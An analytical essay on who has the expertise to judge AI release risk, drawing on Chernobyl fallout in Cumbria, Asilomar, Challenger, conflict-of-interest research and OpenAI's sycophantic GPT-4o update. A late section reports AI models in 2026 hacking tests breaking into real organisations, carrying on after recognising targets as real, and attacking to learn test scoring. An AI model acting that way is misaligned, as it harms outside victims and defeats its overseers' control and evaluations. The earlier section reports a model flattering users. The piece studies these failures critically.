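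Both kinds of expertise help estimate p, the probability that a release goes badly. Suppose testers estimate an 80% chance that a model can attack a hospital's software. Harm also requires criminals to try it before the hospital has protected itself. If the chance of that is 1%, p is 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%, but if it is 50%, p is 40%. When the harm would be 99 times the benefit, release is worthwhile for society only if p is below 1%, so in this example even an accurate technical estimate is not enough to decide whether release is worthwhile.

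AI researchers long shared their work without estimating its social effects. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation by Shevlane that draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes how they routinely put code and trained models online so that other scientists could check them and build on them. The usual questions were whether a system performed as well as its makers claimed and whether they had cited the right literature. OpenAI broke with this custom when it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, holding back the more capable versions until later. The big companies now have safety frameworks that cover misuse, but their thresholds still mostly describe what a model can do.

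### Who counts as an expert

"Ask the public" is too vague a guide to where to find social expertise. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, tried to be more exact. They argued that referring every public decision about technology to the widest democratic process risks paralysis, while leaving them all to the best experts invites popular opposition. Other sociologists had shown that people without scientific credentials can have useful knowledge, but had not said how far this extends.

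Collins and Evans distinguish three levels of expertise, based on what happens when a sociologist studies a group of scientists. At first the sociologist has no expertise in their subject. After enough time among them, he may reach interactional expertise, the ability to hold an interesting conversation with the specialists about their work. Sociologists rarely reach the third level, contributory expertise, which is the ability to add to the work itself.

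This sort of expertise requires experience, but experience alone is not enough. Spending thousands of mornings lying in bed doesn't make you an expert at it, since anyone could do it as well without practice. Certificates also count for little. Collins and Evans treat a scientist with no experience of the relevant specialism as an ordinary citizen. By that standard, a doctorate in machine learning gives its holder no special standing on cybercrime.

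Their main example comes from the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, where thunderstorms in May 1986 deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on long interviews with the sheep farmers there. Scientists first said the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists confidently expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. The last controls in the UK ended on 1 June 2012, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. Near the end, they still applied to eight Cumbrian farms, according to the BBC's *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms*.

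The three-week forecast failed because the scientists had used a model of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills are acid peat, in which caesium stays available to roots, so it kept passing from the soil to the grass to the lambs. The farmers could hardly have corrected this mistake about soil chemistry, but some ecologists could have, and they later told Wynne that they had warned the government at the time.

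Other mistakes were about farming. Scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite would lock up the caesium by spreading it on hillside plots and fencing sheep in on them. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have so little valley grass that, as one farmer put it, the land would have become "a desert in days". Some farmers who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

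The farmers had both technical and social expertise, but the officials did not ask for either. The farmers knew that a hill sheep loses condition when fenced in, which is technical expertise even without a certificate. They also knew what a farmer can do with his lambs in August, and therefore how he will respond to a rule about selling them, which is social expertise.

The farmers had less basis for their claims about where the caesium came from. Many of them blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex whose operators had kept quiet about a serious fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the mix of caesium isotopes clearly showed it came from Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of it did. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had good reason to distrust a confident official statement, but they could not work out from their experience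 of official secrecy how much caesium came from each source.

Collins and Evans read the episode as a meeting between two small groups of experts, only one of which had qualifications. They add that the groups can combine their knowledge if just one of them has interactional expertise, and that this group is then responsible for doing so. The farmers did not have to learn radiochemistry if the scientists were willing to learn about sheep. An AI company and a hospital are in much the same position. The company can learn how hospitals work, but nobody can expect a ward manager to learn how to evaluate a model. When specialists will not make the effort, outsiders sometimes do. Medical researchers began to listen to AIDS activists in San Francisco after the activists had learned the language of the science.

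This kind of standing differs from political rights. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have gained the owners' right to a say in what happened to the sheep, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. Unlike a skill, an owner's right can also be exercised by someone else on his behalf, such as a lawyer.

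Under the theory, the public should sometimes be less involved. In July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type used for spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. Television viewers could not have known what was missing, and people who watch an AI company demonstrate its own model are in the same position.

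### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers who tested it found no such benefit. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of someone with expertise in one field who passes judgment in another where he lacks it.

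Trespassing is easiest to miss when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized and gives the example of the extinction of the dinosaurs, which takes geology, climatology and other sciences to explain. Whether to release a frontier AI model is also a hybridized question. An engineer who answers it from test results alone is trespassing, even if the results are correct, and so is a sociologist who answers it without understanding the tests.

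A trespasser might have one of three good excuses. The other field may be irrelevant, as astrology is to astronomy. The trespasser's own evidence may be conclusive by itself. Or the skills learned in one field may work in the other. Ballantyne thinks people can rarely be confident that any of these is true, and he draws on psychological experiments to support his claim about skills.

In a 1941 study, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target with an air gun. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted their aim with fewer shots than the others. This shows that skills can carry over, although the new task was almost the same as the old one. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure. People can also apply a familiar method where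 it makes no sense. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one child who answered 36 explained that adding is what you do in problems like this.

Ballantyne suggests that trespassers learn the other field, confine their confident answers to narrower questions, or never trespass alone and test their answers on a colleague from the other field. Only the third suggestion suits someone deciding on a release. An engineer cannot realistically master criminology before the launch date, and the question cannot be narrowed because the decision covers the social effects whether or not anyone has studied them. Levy and Varley are more tolerant of trespassing in *Mind the guardrails*, where they argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have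 recognised, but must also know how and to whom to defer.

Ballantyne acknowledges that an outsider who follows this advice may be unable to tell whether the colleague represents the field well. A company that works outside its expertise with the help of one friendly sociologist may therefore not learn much.

### The atomic bomb panel

In June 1945 the US government was deciding how to use the atomic bomb against Japan. A committee advising the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked four physicists for their views: Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. Scientists in Chicago led by James Franck had just urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. On 16 June the four physicists replied that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In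 the same report, they said they had no special competence in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

Part of the recommendation did depend on physics. Nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb, and a failed demonstration might have encouraged Japan to fight on. But whether a successful one would have brought surrender depended on Japan's leaders, and the four had no special knowledge of them. At a government hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

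In fairness to the panel, the committee had asked for an answer, and the final decision lay with others who knew more about politics and war. A disclaimer can also help readers weigh advice, but this one would have helped more if the physicists had attached it to the claim about what would end the war. Stimson would then have known that this claim, unlike an estimate of the bomb's power, was largely a guess.

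The Chicago group also made social forecasts. It warned that secrecy would protect America's lead for a few years at most, and that a surprise attack would make an arms race harder to prevent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Physicists were well placed to make the first forecast, because it depended mostly on how hard a bomb is to build. The second was about trust between governments, and it can't be checked because nobody can observe what would have happened without a surprise attack.

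### Asilomar and the choice of questions

A group of biologists tried to keep to what they knew when deciding how to handle recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues called for a pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, to the estimated hazard of each type of experiment. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings largely off the agenda.

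Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they were making public policy in private. Later scholars have gone further, studying how scientists use rhetoric to insulate themselves from government intervention. Shevlane cites J. Benjamin Hurlbut's essay on Asilomar's legacy among these studies.

Berg defended the narrow agenda on the grounds that the meeting lasted only a few days, safety was urgent, and a debate about the future of human genetics might have prevented any agreement. The technical work has held up well. No epidemic followed, and regulators relaxed many of the precautions as evidence of safety accumulated.

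The defence justifies the biologists' answers better than their choice of questions. Biologists knew better than anyone how long a weakened bacterium might live in a drain, but their training did not equip them to judge whether an escape from the laboratory was the danger that should worry the public most. A meeting can reasonably address one problem at a time, but somebody then has to address the others.

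In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, addressed the question of local consent by halting the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and having a board of non-specialist residents review them. The residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead with some extra precautions. They had gained some of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, enough to ask sensible questions about a laboratory but not to run one. They could also speak for the people living next to the laboratories.

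### A popular update to ChatGPT

By April 2025, OpenAI had a direct measure of how people responded to a new version of its product, but the measure was misleading. The company had updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

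The problem started in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI uses several reward signals to decide which of a model's answers count as successes. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

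The model generally did well on automated tests before launch. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

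OpenAI released the new version because its numbers were good, despite a vague unease about it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. OpenAI has since described the launch as "the wrong call".

The A/B test provided only limited social evidence. It recorded whether real people liked the model, but it could not show whether somebody made a worse decision a week later because a chatbot had agreed with him. Any experienced teacher or therapist knows that the advice people enjoy most does not always help them. Collins and Evans argue that the users of a mass product have expertise its designers need, because they know what it is like to live with it, but a thumbs-up button captures very little of that knowledge.

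OpenAI's understanding of its users was also out of date, which shows that a company can know how its model was trained and still be surprised by what its customers ask for. OpenAI admits that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its work.

The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often object to such updates, their unease is weak evidence. Still, waiting a few days to ask them what was bothering them and write a test for it would have done little harm. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for flattery and, in some cases, to have volunteers try new versions first.

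### How experts and the public see the stakes

Developers may also misread the public because their own outlook is unusual. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, compared the views of about 5,400 American adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts, whom it had found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about themselves, 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them.

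Experts may be more hopeful because they know more about the technology. But many of them also earn their living from it, so they can be right that AI will benefit them and wrong to assume it will benefit everyone else. The public has no special insight into the future either. In the same survey, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but neither figure is strong evidence of what will happen to jobs.

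Collins and Evans put opinion surveys on the political side of a decision, where people have a say because they have a stake in the result. A developer can learn from a survey what people fear and want, but not how a hospital will cope with an attack. Pew found little disagreement on one point, with more than half of each group wanting more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

### Whether social experts can predict anything

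A sceptical engineer could reply that social expertise is not worth much, because the people who claim it predict so badly. Good evidence for this comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

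Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) found something similar among social scientists. In their tournaments, teams forecast monthly changes in American society, including political polarisation, life satisfaction and prejudice. On average, the teams were no more accurate than a sample of the general public or simple statistical models, such as one that projects the historical average. The more accurate teams tended to have expertise in the subject they were forecasting and to use simple models based on past data.

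In the hospital example, the chance that criminals would use the model in time might have been 1% or 50%, and given these findings, a sociologist who put it at 7% would deserve little trust. But engineers who release the model also rely on a guess about that chance, and neither study gives any reason to think that they guess better. The simple statistical models would not help much, because they need past data and a new product has little or none. Van de Poel's conditions on scaling up gradually and being able to stop matter even more when nobody can predict the response.

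Tetlock and Grossmann also asked for harder predictions than the Cumbrian farmers made. The farmers predicted what would happen to a particular kind of sheep behind a fence, not the future of British agriculture. They had watched such sheep all their lives and had quickly seen when they were wrong. People who run the computers in small hospitals have similar knowledge. They can say which machines never receive updates and what stops working when one of them fails, without having to predict how many criminals will attack next year.

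Knowledge like this can help a developer choose which harms to test for. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time before the GPT-4o update, but the idea was of little use until someone turned it into a test that a model had to pass.

It also helps people read early signs. When an inspector measured radiation in one Cumbrian flock, 13 or 14 sheep failed. The inspector measured those again, and only three failed. The farmer didn't know any nuclear physics, but he rightly began to doubt how exact the official figures were, because he knew how much a sheep jumps about while someone holds a counter against it.

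Finally, someone with social expertise is more likely to know whom to ask, which is much of what Levy and Varley mean by deferring well. The right person is often someone with no academic standing, such as a hill farmer or a hospital technician, whom an engineer would not find by searching the research literature. The timing also matters a good deal. The farmers' warning was most useful before the scientists put up the fences, and an AI company will learn most from hospital staff while it is still choosing which tests to run.

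## Why developers misjudge the safety of their own products

A developer can hire good engineers, listen to the right hospital technicians and still conclude that a dangerous product is safe. Some developers lie, but honest ones also misjudge safety, for several separate reasons. A company that guards against one source of error can still be misled by another.

### Interest and sincere judgement

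A company pays the auditor who checks whether its accounts follow the rules, which puts auditors in much the same position as a developer's safety reviewers. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American firms five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in the company. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

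The gap was small, at eight percentage points, and both groups rejected most of the accounts. But none of these auditors had a real client to lose, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a court convicted it of obstructing justice. If imagining a client swayed people this wary, a real client may well have more influence.

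Two further experiments tested whether members of the public can set such a role aside. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if it was close to a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million, so they had a financial reason to be impartial. In the first experiment, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although everyone had read the same documents.

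The advisers knew their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million lower than the professors'.

Changing how the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even those on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their client got a better price, leaned towards the client. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, so a modest effect of pay could have gone unnoticed. Moore and colleagues suggest that once people have argued for one side, its arguments come to mind more easily when they later try to be neutral. If so, an AI company's safety staff would lean towards release after months of working alongside the people who built the model, even if they were paid a flat salary with no shares.

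In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A reviewer's sincere assurance that money played no part is therefore weak evidence.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed research comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported better results for the product and drew more favourable conclusions. Part of this difference could be innocent, since companies have good reason to fund trials of products they already expect to work. But the manufacturers' studies also drew conclusions that agreed with their own results about 17% less often, which choosing promising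 products would not explain.

The usual checks on trial quality did not account for the bias. Sponsors can influence a study in many other ways, from framing the question to choosing which results to publish, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). For example, a company can conduct a well-run trial that compares its new drug with too low a dose of the old one. An AI developer makes the same kind of choice if it tests its safeguards only against unskilled attackers.

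### Warnings that become routine

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C). The company's managers had overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

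When NASA launched Challenger, it had known for years that hot gas was damaging the shuttle's O-rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. She had originally chosen the accident as a case of misconduct, believing that managers broke the rules and risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how, in the thirteenth month of her research, she found that the actions she had taken for violations had followed NASA's own rules.

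Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a fault. *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. When a flight with damaged seals was followed by one with little or no damage, they believed they had fixed the problem. When the damage was worse than they expected, they thought the circumstances were too unusual to recur. Eventually damage was so common that it seemed normal for the machine, and every safe return seemed to confirm that it was harmless.

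The engineers' task was harder than it looks in hindsight. Many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. NASA did stop flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but if it had stopped for every oddity, the shuttle would never have flown. Companies that test AI models face a similar problem: a model can behave oddly in many small ways, and staff have to decide which of them matter.

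NASA also had a review process that should have caught the mistake. Every launch went through four levels of review, in meetings that were open to all and meant to be adversarial. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis, so each level mostly passed on the conclusions of the one below. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests, and an independent safety panel inspected too rarely. Although nobody was hiding the O-ring problem, the reviewers had no separate way to find out how serious it was. Government regulators had the same difficulty with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

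Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights before it retired the shuttle in 2011. At the managers' rate, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been less than one in a million.

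Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were at least a hundred times more optimistic than the independent engineer, so the problem was not just that managers ignored their engineers. Four estimates prove little, but they fall in the order one would expect if having a stake in a product affects judgement of its safety.

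Feynman also criticized NASA's reasoning about safety margins. On one flight, hot gas burned a third of the way into an O-ring. Because tests had shown that a ring failed only when the damage was three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Engineers would call that a failed design, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

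NASA changed its rules for the shuttle's engines in a similar way. American aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA began to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the cracks might grow slowly enough to be harmless. But when each change to a rule has a plausible reason, outsiders may learn more by comparing the latest version with the first than by reading the latest version alone. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its own policy, so outsiders can make this comparison.

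Feynman was unsure whether the managers believed their figure or exaggerated to protect their funding. The loss of a second shuttle suggests that dishonest individuals were not the main problem. After Challenger, the managers responsible moved to other jobs or retired early, and NASA rewrote many of its procedures. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been breaking off for years, and NASA had come to accept that as well. Its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

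### Judges whom the developer chose

A company that doubts its own judgement can ask outside experts, but it usually chooses them itself. In the United States, food makers can add an ingredient without the usual government approval if it is "generally recognized as safe". Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, explain that guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers decide for themselves whether an ingredient qualified, without having to tell the FDA.

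The researchers examined 451 of these decisions from 1997 to 2012, all of which companies had chosen to report. Employees of food additive manufacturers made 22% of the decisions, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). The rest came from consultants or from expert panels that the manufacturers or their consultants had put together. In an editorial on the study, nutrition researcher Nestle (2013) pointed out that manufacturers decided whether an additive was safe, whether to tell the FDA, and who sat on the panels.

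The study also found that the same experts served on many panels. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* defended one of them, an emeritus professor of toxicology, by saying the researchers should be pleased that someone of his calibre took part. An expert's experience is valuable, but it does not remove the problem of who chose him for the panel.

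Suppose ten toxicologists are equally competent and honest, and five of them would approve a doubtful additive. If somebody picks three at random, all three will approve it about one time in twelve. A manufacturer that knows their past opinions can pick three who will all approve it, even though none of them is biased.

Neltner and colleagues counted financial ties rather than harmful additives, so their study does not show how often the panels were wrong. A decade later, Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) found in *Out of balance* that conflicts of interest persisted. An AI company that selects its own outside testers can likewise choose agreeable ones, unless someone else must approve the choice. Anthropic's Trust, for example, approves the reviewers of the company's risk reports.

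### When the safety argument is wrong

Even experts with no stake in the answer can make a mistake, which is why Hansson thought that Ms. Smith could rationally worry about a risk that engineers called tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point into a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that a catastrophe happens, A means that the argument for safety is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only P(X | A). Suppose it puts this at one in a billion, that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

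P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

So the report supports a risk estimate of only about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the figure it gives. Almost all of this risk comes from the second term. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, but a second, independent argument for safety could reduce it a great deal.

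An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Experts also make mistakes when they know that lives are at stake. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

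A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, made the subtler mistake of leaving out the chance that its own analysis was wrong. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The report put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

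The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument that all of its reviewers had missed. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was probably safe all along.

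When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, a flaw in the reasoning is a cause for concern because the true risk has almost no room to be lower and plenty to be higher. If the estimate were 50%, the flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause the disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger launch, adds that worries about tiny probabilities have little bearing on AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for it are far from tiny.

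The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was better built, because each argument still applied if the one before it failed. Physicists first argued that any microscopic black holes the collider made would evaporate. They then argued that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. Their third argument was that if black holes could be both stable and uncharged, any kind that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Even so, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

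Anthropic's August 2026 case for low risk from misaligned AI rests on eight main claims. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the case needs all eight to be true and each has an independent 5% chance of being false. At least one would be false about a third of the time. If the risk is 1% when the argument is sound and 10% when it isn't, the overall risk is 0.66 × 1% + 0.34 × 10%, or about 4%. However, the case may not need every claim, because some may serve as backups for others, as the arguments about black holes do. Readers should therefore ask which claims could be false without invalidating the rest.

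### What a "safe" verdict is worth

The more often an assessor passes dangerous products, the less reassuring it is that a product has passed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous. Two assessors each pass 95% of the safe products, but the careful assessor also passes 10% of the dangerous ones, and the lax assessor passes half of them.

| | Careful assessor | Lax assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products that pass | 855 | 855 |
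| Dangerous products that pass | 10 | 50 |
| All products that pass | 865 | 905 |
| Chance that a product is dangerous after a pass | 10/865, or 1.2% | 50/905, or 5.5% |

Before the assessment, the chance that a product was dangerous was 10%. A pass from the careful assessor lowers that chance to less than 1.25%, while a pass from the lax one leaves it above 5%. Yet the two assessors pass similar numbers of products, so the public could not easily distinguish them by their approval rates. It would have to wait for accidents or test both assessors on products that someone else already knew to be dangerous.

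A developer can gain a lot from a lax assessor. The developer described earlier bears little of the harm, so it gains by releasing at any risk below 9.2%, while society's limit is 1%. At an estimated risk of 10%, it would hold the product back, but a pass from a lax assessor lowers the estimate to 5.5% and makes release profitable. Even a pass from the careful assessor would not quite justify release for society.

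If a second lax assessor also passed the product, the risk would fall to about 3%, provided the two made their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same test report, as NASA's reviewers relied on the same engineers, the second pass would lower the risk very little.

### Safety tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed breaches that arose from tests of how well models could hack. To measure this, the testers gave the models targets to attack and removed some of the usual safeguards. This was acceptable only if the models could not reach real systems.

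OpenAI models found an unknown flaw in a piece of software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know until days after Hugging Face had detected and contained the breach, according to Mint's *Experimental AI systems have been going on hacking sprees*. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records of more than 141,000 tests. It found three cases, going back to April, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, according to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026). Two of the organisations had not known about it. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. In Meta's case, a mistake in setting up the test had given a model internet access, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*.

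However well the testers in these incidents had designed the tasks, their safety case began with the assumption that the models had no internet access, and that assumption was wrong. Anthropic's models were wrongly told that they had no internet access and were taking part in a simulation. In one case, a model correctly identified a system as real in its written reasoning, then went back to treating it as simulated. In another, a model recognised that its target was real but carried on, sometimes reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Only the most advanced of the three models stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

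These accounts show no sign that anyone distorted a judgement for money. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests the day it began reviewing the transcripts. But breaches from April went unnoticed until July, and Anthropic started looking only because a competitor had found a problem of its own.

Outside reviewers added information that the companies had not supplied. OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that the models seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would not remove that motive.

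Outsiders can also have interests to protect, and they are not always more careful than developers. Irregular, a security firm running the evaluation for Meta, said that the incident involved neither an escape from a sealed environment nor a sophisticated attack. That may be right, but Irregular was also defending its own work. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute has no AI model to sell, so evaluators can make this kind of mistake without a commercial interest.

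### What developers know best

Developers often know their products better than anyone else does. Thiokol's engineers understood the danger to the O-rings better than the people who overruled them. Anthropic had the records of what its models had done, which let it find breaches that two of the victims had missed. An outsider without those records might never have found the breaches.

Developers can also check their own work well. Feynman admired how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. After the programmers had tested their code, a separate group within the same programme, whose job was to find their mistakes, examined it as a hostile customer would. NASA treated any error this group found as very serious and studied how it had arisen. The group found only about six in all. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

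Developers sometimes also report things that hurt them. Anthropic published its three breaches, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected. Such reports deserve more trust than reassuring ones. Suppose an assessor is reluctant to fail anything, so it passes 99% of the safe products and half of the dangerous ones. Among the same 1,000 products, it would fail 50 dangerous ones and only 9 safe ones. A product it fails has an 85% chance of being dangerous, while one it passes still has a 5% chance. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its highest danger level is better evidence than its finding that the safeguards were good enough.

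Admitting to a dangerous capability can hurt a company, but it can also attract customers and investors, who pay for capable models. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is. Shelving a finished model is more convincing evidence of concern than a warning, because the company gives up the sales.

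## When several developers can each release alone

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public by shelving it, but it could not stop another company from releasing an equally dangerous model. If several companies can build the same technology, one company's misjgudgment is enough for it to be released, however careful the others are.

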